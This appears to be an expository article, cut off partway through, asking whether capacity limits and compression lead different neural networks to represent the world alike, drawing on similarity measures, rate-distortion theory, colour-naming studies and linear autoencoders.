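# Does compression under limited capacity make different AI systems represent the world alike?

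## What it means for AI systems to share representations, and why capacity might matter

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random values and gradually changes them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Two networks that start from different random values finish with different parameters, yet inputs that produce similar activity inside one often produce similar activity inside the other. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting values. The four reached almost the same accuracy, from 58.65% to 58.84%. Many individual units (artificial neurons) in one network had a near-perfect counterpart in another, but some had none. In the first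 layer, the worst-matched units correlated at only about 0.3 with their best partner. Small groups of units in different networks represented much the same information but divided it among their units differently. In Li and colleagues' illustration, one network might use six units to represent the variation among human faces and another might use five.

One explanation for why different AI systems share representations is that their capacity is limited. A system that can't store everything must drop detail, and if it keeps whatever predicts best, different systems given the same data will keep the same things. A rival explanation is that a large enough system can reach the best available solution, and that all large systems reach the same one. These explanations seem to lead to opposite predictions about how agreement changes as networks gain capacity. They are hard to test, partly because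 "capacity" and "agreement" each have several meanings.

### Representation, capacity and fit

A representation is the vector, or list of numbers, of internal activity that a model produces for an input. Researchers usually read it from a single layer. In one of the later layers of Li and colleagues' classifiers, it has 4,096 numbers for each photograph. The tenth number in one network need not correspond to the tenth in another, so comparing the lists number by number is pointless. Researchers instead give both models the same inputs and compare how each model's representations of those inputs relate to one another. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University describes this as "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). Representational similarity is the degree to which two models agree on those relations,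 according to a stated measure.

Capacity is how much a model can store or pass on. It can be measured in hidden units (the width of a layer), parameters or bits, and these measures can differ widely. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) studies a purely linear network with 200 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output. The network has 20,100 weights, but because two linear steps in a row amount to one, it can compute only what 200 weights could. It can fit noisy targets exactly only up to about 200 examples. The number of units also doesn't determine the number of bits. Each unit holds a real number, so even a layer of two units can tell thousands of inputs apart if those numbers are precise enough. A layer becomes a bottleneck when it has fewer units than it needs to carry all the relevant information.

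A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, so that its training error is about zero. Wide image classifiers often do this with more neurons than they need. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that about 100 neurons picked at random from a wide network's last hidden layer still classified almost all the training images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, about 200 were enough. Imperfect fit means that some training error remains because the model lacks the capacity for all the detail in its data. An overparameterised network has more units or parameters than the function it computes requires. This doesn't depend on how well the network fits its training set, so a network full of duplicate neurons is overparameterised even if it fits badly.

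### Three measures on four inputs

Suppose model A has two units and represents four pictures as cat (−2, −1), dog (−2, 1), car (2, −1) and lorry (2, 1). The first number separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates small things from large ones. Model B represents the same pictures as cat (2, −4), dog (−2, −4), car (2, 4) and lorry (−2, 4). No picture has the same pair of numbers in both models, but B's representations are just A's rotated 90 degrees and doubled in size.

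Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. Because the weights can take any values, the score stays the same under any invertible linear change to either representation, such as a rotation, stretch or shear.

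Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the inner products between every pair of inputs, after subtraction of the mean, and asks how closely the two tables of inner products match. With the representations as matrices X and Y, one row per input, the linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared entries. Rotation and overall rescaling leave it alone. Unequal stretching does not.

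Nearest-neighbour overlap is simpler. It is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over inputs.

All three measures give 1 for A and B. In a copy of A with the second coordinate multiplied by 4, cat and dog are 8 apart instead of 2, while cat and car are still 4 apart. Between A and this copy, CCA is still 1, but CKA falls to 512/1088, or about 0.47. The cat's nearest neighbour is now the car, and overlap at k = 1 drops to zero.

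| Compared with model A | CCA | CKA | Overlap (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B (turned and doubled) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A with second axis × 1.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| A with second axis × 4 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |

CCA's tolerance of invertible linear changes is defensible, since the next layer of a network can undo any such change and produce the same output. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who proposed CKA for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, reply that training is sensitive to scale and that the same directions are large in separately trained networks. They also tested the measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, where a good measure should match each layer to the same layer in another copy. CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the better of two plain CCA scores.

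Kornblith and colleagues proved that once a layer has as many units as there are test inputs, any measure that ignores the same differences as CCA gives the same score whatever the representation. With four centred inputs, three units are already enough for CCA to give a score of 1 to practically any pair of models. This matters for any study of capacity, because widening a network while keeping the test set small can raise the CCA score even if the representations are no more alike.

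The middle row of the table shows that models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges measures by strength in this way, and traces several disputes about convergence to researchers testing criteria of different strengths on the same models. The neighbour score also depends on the size of the test set. With k fixed, a larger set packs the inputs closer together, so the test becomes finer and the score tends to fall. A high CKA score does not show that training produced the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 among untrained language models with random parameters and 0.612 among trained ones.

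### Information, geometry and use

Model A and its stretched copies keep the same information, since anyone with one set of coordinates can recover the other exactly. They differ in geometry, the pattern of distances and angles among the inputs. How later layers use a representation is a separate matter from both, because a network's activity can carry a distinction that has no effect on its output.

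Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, proved that networks with one hidden layer can compute the same function with very different representational geometries. For example, one can add a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, or split a neuron into duplicates that together make the same contribution to the output. With the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values and cuts negative ones to zero, one can also double the incoming weights and halve the outgoing ones. Each of these changes preserves the output for every input but can alter the inner products between the inputs' hidden representations. The range of geometries compatible with a single function grows with the network's width, up to a high ceiling. For four inputs in general position, five neurons beyond the minimum are enough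 for the geometry to correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any reference pattern. Networks that compute different functions can also have very similar geometries.

A similarity score may also reflect whichever features dominate the systems' activity. *Representation biases* (2025), a paper on mismatches between representation and computation, raises the possibility that the easiest features dominate in every system, whether or not they matter most to what the system computes.

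### What each explanation predicts

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases the compression account on the physical resources that all computation uses, which put every system under constant pressure to save bits. An exact description of an apple would need something like 10²⁵ numbers, but for most purposes a position, a momentum and a few others are enough.

The four pictures illustrate why this should make different systems alike. Suppose a model must rebuild A's coordinates from a single number. Dropping the animal–vehicle axis adds 16 to the summed squared error and dropping the size axis adds 4, so every model that minimises the error keeps the animal–vehicle axis, whatever its random start. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, generalises this trade-off. If the animal–vehicle axis is shrunk until both axes have equal spread,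 the model must still discard something, but the data no longer determine what. Limited capacity therefore produces agreement only where some details in the data clearly matter more than others for the models' objective, and the models share that objective.

If limited capacity makes models represent the world alike, their representations should be most similar when capacity limits what they can store. Similarity should fall as capacity grows, because spare capacity can hold details that vary from one training run to the next. The explanation would gain support if narrowing a bottleneck, with the data unchanged, made separately trained models more alike. Finding that models short of capacity kept different information, or that models with ample capacity agreed even on fine details, would weaken it.

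A narrow layer does not guarantee that two models will represent the world alike. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with a final representation of only two units. Two runs with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 scored just 0.55 on a CCA measure, the most forgiving of the three described above. Some structure did recur, such as trucks lying next to automobiles. Two real numbers can easily carry a ten-way label, so these models had few units but were not short of bits. The result leaves open whether a shortage of bits would guarantee agreement.

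In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) use comparisons of vision and language models to argue that AI systems are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They propose three pressures that drive this convergence, none of which requires capacity to be limited.

Their capacity hypothesis holds that if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it, because it can express more functions. Two small models may each learn a different approximation, while two large ones both learn the best representation. Continued convergence among models that already have more capacity than they need would support this hypothesis. Large models that come close to the best achievable loss but still represent the world differently would count against it. Theiss and colleagues show how that could happen, since even a unique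 best function does not determine the geometry of the representation.

The second pressure is task generality. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so adding tasks should shrink the set of solutions. Researchers can isolate this effect by adding tasks while keeping the architecture and size fixed, then measuring whether similarity rises. Theiss and colleagues dispute that task difficulty alone is enough to shrink the set. If networks grow along with their tasks, as they mostly have in practice, the number of ways to implement a solution need not shrink.

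The third factor is simplicity, since Huh and colleagues hold that training tends to find simple fits, and that this tendency is stronger in bigger models. The abundance explanation relies most on this factor, because it offers a reason why spare capacity might go unused. Theiss and colleagues give it some mathematical support by showing that, under stated conditions, choosing the network with the smallest weights among all those that compute the same function can restore a single geometry that stays the same at every width. If simplicity makes large models agree, weakening the pressure towards small weights should make them diverge while they fit equally well. Finding no divergence would count against the hypothesis.

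Models may also represent the world alike for more ordinary reasons than compression. Those trained on the same data may agree only about the quirks of that data, as Quanta Magazine notes, and those of the same design may agree because of the design. *When Representations Align*, a theory of large, flexible networks, derives similar representations from the learning process itself. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) favour compression as the reason brains and networks resemble each other, but they propose a test of the null hypothesis that shared data, task and architecture explain the resemblance. Their test would hold data and architecture fixed and vary the changes of condition that a model meets in training. If the null hypothesis is right, accuracy on familiar data should account for most of the similarity to brains. If compression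 is at work, exposure to the right kinds of change should add to the similarity, because a shortcut that fails under new conditions needs a growing list of exceptions, which take extra information to encode.

### Why model size cannot settle it

One way to test this is to train models of several sizes and see whether the larger ones resemble one another more. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider image networks do, but larger models usually fit better as well. Two poorly fitted models can differ because they make different errors, so improving fit could raise similarity and hide any loss of similarity caused by spare capacity. Parameter counts also do not show whether a model's capacity is limited relative to its task. A model with billions of parameters may have too little capacity for the text of the web, while a far smaller classifier can memorise fifty thousand photographs.

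Umar and Laio took another route, keeping the network fixed and changing the amount of data. They trained copies of their linear network on separate noisy samples from the same rule and derived the correlation ρ between what two copies learn. Write α for the number of examples divided by the number of inputs, and S for the ratio of signal to noise. Then

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1, and ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

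With S = 5, the correlation is 0.83 when there are twice as many examples as inputs, too many for the network to fit them all. It falls to zero when the numbers are equal (α = 1) and the network can only just fit every example exactly, then recovers to 0.36 with half as many examples as inputs. At α = 1, fitting the noisy examples exactly requires very large weights in directions where the inputs barely vary, and those weights reflect the noise in one particular sample. Experiments with ReLU networks and with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 showed the same dip, though some agreement remained in the ReLU networks.

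So agreement need not rise or fall steadily with capacity. It does not simply track performance either. With very few examples, a higher signal-to-noise ratio brought closer agreement but worse error on new inputs. However, each copy had its own training sample, so these results mix the effect of spare capacity with the effect of having less training data.

A more direct comparison would be to train models of different sizes on the same data and stop them at the same training loss. If similarity then falls with size, that favours compression. If it still rises, something other than fit is raising it, and simplicity is the natural candidate. If it stays flat, size affected similarity only through fit, as the capacity hypothesis would predict. Even this comparison is flawed, because a large model stopped early is not equivalent to a small model that has run out of capacity.

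## Colour words and the theory of lossy compression

Rate-distortion theory, part of the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a cleaner starting point than comparisons of trained models. For simple kinds of data, it can be used to calculate what a system with a fixed capacity, measured in bits, should keep and what it should drop.

### The fewest bits for a given error

Take a source X, such as a photograph or a set of measurements, and a representation Z that has to stand in for it. A distortion function d(X, Z) gives the cost of using Z in place of X. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, define the rate-distortion function in essentially this way:

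R(D) = min I(X; Z), over all Z for which the average of d(X, Z) is at most D.

The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits, R, that keep the average error within D. Its inverse gives the lowest average error possible with R bits.

The definition doesn't specify which errors count. In one case that Arumugam and colleagues survey, an agent learns a simplified model of its environment, and the distortion is the largest squared difference between an action's value in the real environment and its value in the simplified one. The agent can discard any detail, however conspicuous, that doesn't affect the value of its actions without adding to the distortion.

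For a Gaussian (bell-curve) source with variance σ², and squared error as the distortion, the function is

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D below σ², and zero otherwise.

A system that uses no bits can only guess the mean, and its average error is σ². Solving for the error gives D = σ² · 2^(−2R), so each additional bit divides the error by four.

Now suppose the source has several independent Gaussian components and the system must divide its bits among them. The total error, as *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) writes it, is

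D = σ₁² · 2^(−2R₁) + … + σₘ² · 2^(−2Rₘ), where R₁ + … + Rₘ = R.

A sliver of extra rate on any component lowers that component's error by 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) times the error it still has, for each bit spent. The next sliver should therefore always go to the component with the largest remaining error. Spending this way brings the largest error down until it equals the next largest. The two then fall together until they meet another, and so on. When the bits run out, every component that received any has the same remaining error, θ. A component whose variance was below θ to begin with has received nothing:

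Dᵢ = min(θ, σᵢ²) and Rᵢ = max(0, ½ log₂(σᵢ²/θ)).

Engineers call this rule reverse water-filling and call θ the water level. Lecture slides from Linköping University derive the rule by Lagrange optimisation, the usual method for minimising a quantity under a constraint.

Measurements in real data are rarely independent. The standard remedy, which *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) restates, is to rotate the data onto axes along which they are uncorrelated and apply the rule to the variance along each axis. Each "component" is then a direction in the data that may combine many of the original measurements.

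### Berries, with and without poison

Suppose a packing machine records four independent properties of berries: size, with variance 16; sweetness, with variance 4; firmness, with variance 1; and toxin content, with variance 0.25. Errors on all four count equally. With no bits, the total error is 21.25.

The first bit goes to size and cuts its error from 16 to 4, the same as the error for sweetness. The next two bits go equally to size and sweetness and reduce both errors to 1. So with 3 bits the rates are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the total error is 3.25. Splitting those 3 bits evenly over all four properties would have left an error of about 7.5. Another 3 bits, one each for size, sweetness and firmness, reduce those errors to 0.25. With 6 bits the rates are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the total error is 1.

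The larger budget keeps everything the smaller one does and adds to it. Properties enter in decreasing order of variance. Sweetness starts to receive bits once the budget passes 1 bit, firmness once it passes 3 and toxin once it passes 6. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) notes that when the budget is very small, only the component with the largest variance receives any bits.

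An animal that eats the berries has different stakes. Say that a squared error about toxin costs it 64 times as much as the same error about anything else. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) derives a weighted form of water-filling for a related problem. In the berry case it is enough to multiply each variance by its weight. Toxin then counts as 0.25 × 64 = 16, the same as size. With 3 bits, the budget equation is

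½ log₂(16/θ) + ½ log₂(4/θ) + ½ log₂(16/θ) = 3,

which gives θ = 2^(4/3), or about 2.52. Firmness, at 1, lies below that level and gets nothing.

| Bits spent on | Size | Sweetness | Firmness | Toxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, 3 bits | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine, 6 bits | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Animal, 3 bits | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Animal, 6 bits | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Given the same berries and the same 3 bits, the two systems keep different information, and each uses its bits poorly by the other's standard. If all errors count equally, the animal's description has an error of 6.08, compared with 3.25 for the machine's. Under the animal's weights, the machine's description has a weighted error of 19, compared with 8.56 for the animal's.

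### What this predicts about different systems

If AI systems compress well, they should all keep the distinctions that are common and harmful to miss, as the machine and the animal both keep size. Being common matters because the theory averages over inputs. A distinction that matters for one berry in a thousand gets the same priority as one that matters for every berry only if missing it is about a thousand times as harmful. Systems should disagree about distinctions near the cut-off, such as firmness, because whether they are kept depends on the number of bits available. A distinction that is useful to only one system should appear only in that system, at least when bits are scarce.

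At 6 bits the animal records all four properties, and above 6 bits so does the machine. One rough measure of overlap adds up the smaller of the two rates for each property. The overlap is 56% of the budget at 3 bits, 62.5% at 6 and 81% at 12. So for systems with different stakes, extra capacity makes the contents more alike, which is the opposite of what the compression explanation predicts. For systems with the same stakes and the same data, the optimal rates are identical at every budget.

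Rate-distortion theory can therefore explain why systems with limited capacity would agree, but not why agreement would fall as capacity grows. To explain that, we must also assume that beyond some point extra detail no longer improves performance on the task, and that training fills the spare capacity with arbitrary details. This assumption is plausible for a classifier with ten labels to learn, but false for the berries, where one more bit always reduces the error.

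Another limit of the theory is that it determines how much information about each component is kept, but not how that information is arranged geometrically, so two optimal systems could keep the same information and still score low on CKA.

It also describes the best possible system, which training may not find. In general, reaching the limit requires encoding long runs of berries together, whereas a neural network usually represents its inputs one at a time. Training may stop well short of the optimum, and two runs may miss it in different ways. (Toy networks with more features than neurons do ration their space by importance, but what they are short of is dimensions, not bits.)

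### Colour words as a compression problem

In the berry example the cost of each error is simply an assumption. For a real system someone has to find a defensible one. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, offers a way to do it: choose a target Y, and count as distortion only the loss of information about Y. The best representation Z of an input X then minimises

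I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y).

The first term is the representation's complexity, the number of bits it keeps about the input. The second is its accuracy, the number of bits it keeps about the target. β sets how much complexity a bit of accuracy is worth. Z depends on Y only through X, so accuracy can never exceed complexity, and when β is 1 or less, keeping no information is at least as good as any alternative. As β grows, the best representation keeps more information. The highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity forms a curve, and no system can lie above it.

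Colour naming is a good test because people can distinguish far more colours than they have everyday words for, and because the data cover many languages. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. It also used American English naming data for the same chips.

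Zaslavsky and colleagues treated naming as a game between two people. The speaker has a somewhat imprecise colour in mind and picks a word for it, and the listener uses the word to make the best possible guess at the colour. The model represents the imprecision as a Gaussian distribution in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space designed so that distance approximates perceived difference. The width of the Gaussian is the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. The model also requires an estimate of how often speakers want to mention each colour. The researchers estimated this from the naming data, averaged it over languages, and tested the model on languages they had left out of the average. The only number they then had to fit for each language was β.

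All the languages came close to the curve. A language's shortfall is roughly the accuracy it gives up compared with the best possible system of equal complexity. The average shortfall was 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.70 for an earlier theory of efficient naming that measures complexity by the number of common colour terms. The optimal systems also grouped the chips much as the real languages do. On a measure of mismatch where 0 means identical groupings, they scored 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the earlier theory.

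On this account, languages differ in where they sit on the curve, so one with a few broad colour terms can be as efficient as one with many narrow terms. They differ in the way the packing machine does at 3 bits and at 6, where the stakes are the same but the capacity is not. As β rises, the optimal system gains categories in sudden steps. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) reports that this sequence roughly matches the order that the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for how languages acquire colour terms. The paper also extends the account to names for artifacts and animals, and finds that aspects of the hierarchy of animal names lie along the theoretical limit.

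However, the speakers also share human eyes, and the model builds human colour perception into its meanings. Any sensible grouping of nearby colours in CIELAB space might be fairly efficient. Outperforming the earlier theory does not rule this out, because that theory was also based on efficiency and used the same perceptual space.

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game, with no human language to copy, and varied the channel between them. The networks invented naming systems whose trade-offs between complexity and accuracy looked strikingly similar to those of human languages. The systems' efficiency and narrow range of complexity depended on the messages being discrete, which limits the channel's capacity. This is good evidence that limited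 capacity can lead separately trained systems to similar trade-offs. But the evidence concerns the messages that networks exchange, and their internal representations could still differ.

A different bottleneck arises when each generation learns a language from a limited set of examples. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) attributes the efficiency of human colour terms to this process combined with communication.

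### Language models naming colours

Many large language models do not easily reproduce English colour naming, even though they learn from text that contains colour words. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models from six families to name the 330 colour chips in English. They presented each colour as three numbers for its red, green and blue content or, to models that accept images, as a coloured square.

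The models varied widely, and their colour naming was often simpler than English speakers'. Larger models and those with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) generally matched English more closely. Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 approximated English well, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did not. Some models that did not match English produced categories resembling those of other languages in the World Color Survey, including languages with very little text online.

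Smaller models' simpler colour naming can't be due to a lack of storage, as the water-filling rule would suggest. A complete table assigning one of the eleven basic English colour terms to each of 330 chips takes about 1,140 bits, and many of these models have billions of parameters. The simpler naming must reflect what training rewarded or how well the model handled the prompt.

*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds a similar split in models that work with both images and text. They name prototypical colours much as people do but diverge significantly on others. The models converge on 21 common terms instead of the 11 basic categories from human studies. Some keep to the core words, while others add modifiers for lightness. The models also give the same colour different names on different objects, and the choice of language model affects the naming independently of the visual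 part. The agreement on prototypes fits the prediction about common distinctions, but the effect of the language model is harder to explain by compression alone.

Imel and Zaslavsky simulated language change to test whether models merely repeat English. They began by randomly assigning between 2 and 14 invented words to colours. A model saw a small sample of labelled colours and then labelled all 330. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation. In theory, if all the learners share prior expectations and update them by Bayes' rule, a chain like this ends up reflecting those expectations, whatever system it started from.

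The four models in this experiment, Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, turned random systems into efficient ones and came near the curve after about four generations. Only Gemini covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three settled at the simple end of the curve. The task may explain some of the gap between Gemini and the others, since a model has to generalise from dozens of examples in its prompt (84 in the 14-word condition). As a check, Imel and Zaslavsky shifted the finished systems around the hue axis. This made Gemini's systems significantly less efficient and less like human ones, so their efficiency depended on where the boundaries fell. For the other models the check was inconclusive.

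Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a bias towards efficient compression that goes beyond mimicry. Their prompt supports this, since it mentioned only "features" and never colour. But the case is weakened by their test of the same procedure with Gemini on circles that varied in radius and in the angle of a spoke. Gemini struggled when it received these as pairs of numbers and formed compact categories only when it saw pictures. They attribute this to a probable lack of web text linking such numbers to anything perceptual. By the same reasoning, the success with colour numbers may depend heavily on the many web pages that pair those numbers with colours. All the models also did badly at English naming when they received CIELAB coordinates, even though these match human perception better. Shared training data could therefore still explain the agreement.

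### Two models at the same point on the curve

Colour naming tests a model's answers, whereas Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, studied the internal activity of language models. They estimated how much information this activity carries about the text before a given point (complexity) and the text after it (accuracy, which they call expressivity). They scaled every representation to unit length, placed random reference points on the resulting sphere, and measured how evenly the representations spread over those points. The less the representations spread when the neighbouring words are known, the more information they carry about those words. The estimates used 10,000 samples of web text.

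OLMo 2 is a family of openly documented models. In the first phase of training, the versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters gained information about the following text. In the second, they slowly lost information about the preceding text and moved towards the bound. The version with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound.

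The model with the fewest parameters was the worst at discarding unneeded information, which is hard to square with a simple account in which small models must discard information and large ones can keep it. Finding a compact representation may itself take parameters. If so, a shortage of parameters and a shortage of bits in the representation could have opposite effects on compression. The models also differed by size in what they kept. The smallest devoted proportionally more of its information to single tokens (words or pieces of words) and less to their context, which is at least compatible with the idea that larger systems add finer distinctions.

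Conklin and colleagues use the straight line on which accuracy equals complexity as their bound, but they acknowledge that the true frontier may lie below it, so a model could miss the line and still be close to the best achievable. They also suggest that input and output become hard to tell apart over longer stretches of text, since both come from the same distribution. This could bring accuracy and complexity close together even in a model that discards little irrelevant detail. There is also an older disagreement about whether networks generally go through a compression phase. Earlier work on small networks traced the phase to the choice of activation function, and other work found that networks can generalise without such a phase.

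When Conklin and colleagues placed many open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on the same plot, the models clustered near one point on the bound. They take this to suggest that the models converge on a similar information structure, but the inference is weak because a position on the plot consists of two totals, and the same totals can cover different contents. The machine and the animal, for example, both use 3 bits, but only one of them records toxin. They also write in their abstract that each model compresses differently, probably because of differences in data and training recipe. The clustering shows that the models strike a similar balance, but finding out whether they keep the same information would require comparing them input by input.

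### Whether people compress differently

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with more than 40 models, which had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. It used three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The data include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

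Shani and colleagues found each model's categories by grouping its vectors for the items with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together. They scored agreement with human categories on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. Vectors from the input layer averaged about 0.45, and those from each model's best layer about 0.55. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times larger. Even word2vec and GloVe, simple methods from 2013 and 2014 that give each word a fixed vector, rivalled recent language models. The broad outlines of human categories seem easy to recover from the statistics of text, and doing so seems to require neither large capacity nor severely limited capacity.

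Agreement was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector lay to the vector for its category name and correlated this with human typicality ratings. At the input layer, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most text-generating models. It was even lower at the layers that separated categories best. Limited capacity would produce this pattern of coarse agreement and fine disagreement, but so would other causes. The measure may also miss information about typicality that a model encodes in some form other than the angle between two word vectors.

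Shani and colleagues claim that models compress more efficiently than people do. They scored each set of categories by adding two quantities: the number of bits that a category label gives about which item it is, and the average squared distance of items from the centre of their category. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. They conclude that models tend towards statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because these support flexible reasoning.

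Much of that result comes from the method. K-means chooses groups that keep squared distances from their centres small, and those distances make up half the score. People sorting robins from chairs aren't trying to minimise distances between vectors in a language model. Their categories would score as inefficient on this test even if they suited human purposes perfectly, just as the animal's record of the berries is inefficient by the packing machine's standard.

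Colour naming supports this reading, because human languages turned out to be close to optimal when the target came from human perception. How well people seem to compress depends on the target, so neither study establishes that people in general compress well or badly. Models may still have some advantage. In the colour experiment, Gemini's chains became more efficient than those of human participants, even though the target was based on human perception rather than k-means. But the human participants had to learn and remember arbitrary words for colours, while Gemini had the examples in its prompt.

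The studies also disagree about whether compression matters for ability. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between their score and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Conklin and colleagues found that models closer to their bound did better across six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52 over 47 models. But Shani's score measures how tightly a list of nouns falls into clusters, while Conklin's measures how much of what a model retains about the preceding text is matched by information about what follows.

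Dittrich and Kinne propose to reconcile such differences with a common principle by treating brains and artificial networks as different operating points on one frontier. In their account, brains signal sparsely because energy is scarce, while networks can use dense activity because computation is plentiful. The risk is that almost any difference can be explained as a different operating point. For colour words the idea can be tested, because a single number per language has to reproduce a whole map of categories, and it largely does. No one has done the equivalent for furniture and birds. That would require choosing a target outside both systems, such as how well a category predicts an item's unseen properties, and then comparing people and models at the same number of bits.

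If different things count as errors for people and for models, more capacity would not necessarily give them the same priorities, though it may let each represent both sets of distinctions. They would share the broad categories, since nearly any purpose requires telling birds from furniture, but would share gradations within a category only where those are useful to both.

There is some evidence that training can change which information a model keeps while the total amount stays about the same. Conklin argues in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that training on human preferences changes what counts as distortion, because the target becomes the response people prefer instead of the next word. Conklin and colleagues found that such training can increase the information a model carries about which of two responses people prefer, while barely changing the model's complexity. This resembles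 moving from the machine's row of the table to the animal's, with the total held at 3 bits. Colour naming shows a similar pattern in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose agreement with English colour names rose only slightly during the long first stage of training on text and improved mostly during instruction tuning. Some of that later gain, however, may simply come from the model getting better at answering the question.

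## Small solvable networks: what a bottleneck fixes and what it leaves free

Rate-distortion theory leaves open how a system arranges the information it keeps and whether training finds the best solution. For some small networks, researchers can answer both questions exactly by writing down every best solution and, under idealised conditions, working out which one training reaches.

### Two hidden units for three directions

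An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. A linear autoencoder uses only weighted sums. Suppose the input x has three uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9, 4 and 1, and the hidden layer has two units. The encoder E turns the three coordinates into two numbers, and the decoder W turns those two back into three, so the output is WEx. Training minimises the average squared error.

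Two units can carry only two directions of the input. Dropping the third coordinate leaves an error of 1, dropping the second leaves 4, and dropping the first leaves 9. Every other choice of two directions also leaves more than 1, so every optimum keeps the first two coordinates. The network is limited in units, not bits, so its output reproduces those two coordinates exactly and the third not at all.

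But many hidden layers do the job equally well. One optimal network has hidden activity (x₁, x₂). Another has (x₁, 3x₂), and its decoder divides the second number by three. In general the optima are

E = VUᵀ and W = UV⁻¹,

where Uᵀ picks out the two kept directions and V is any invertible 2 × 2 matrix. Kunin (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, traces the ambiguity to this symmetry: without a penalty on the weights, the autoencoder learns which plane to keep but not the principal directions within it.

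CCA scores any two of these networks at 1. CKA scores the two just described at 0.62, and stretching the first coordinate in one network and the second in the other can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. So two autoencoders can keep the same information and make identical errors while their geometries have almost nothing in common.

If the variances are 9, 4 and 4, even the information the network keeps is partly arbitrary. The second unit can carry the second coordinate, the third, or any direction in the plane between them, and the error is 4 in every case. One run might keep the second coordinate and another the third, and CCA between them would be only 0.5. A finite sample almost never has an exact tie. If its variances are 4.1 and 3.9, every optimal network for that sample keeps the same direction, but networks trained on another sample may keep a different one. Networks with a bottleneck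 can therefore agree because of chance variation in the sample they share.

Shi and colleagues proved that a network with too few hidden units to represent the true distances cannot reduce its error relative to an accurate model below a certain minimum, regardless of the optimiser or the amount of training data. Two networks that are equally short of units can still match each other if their best solution is unique. Limited capacity might therefore make small models resemble one another without making them resemble larger ones.

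### How the starting weights set the geometry

Shi and colleagues also worked out which optimum the autoencoder reaches under gradient flow, an idealised form of training that follows the slope of the loss in infinitely small steps. They assumed a gap between the last variance kept and the first one dropped, such as the gap between 4 and 1.

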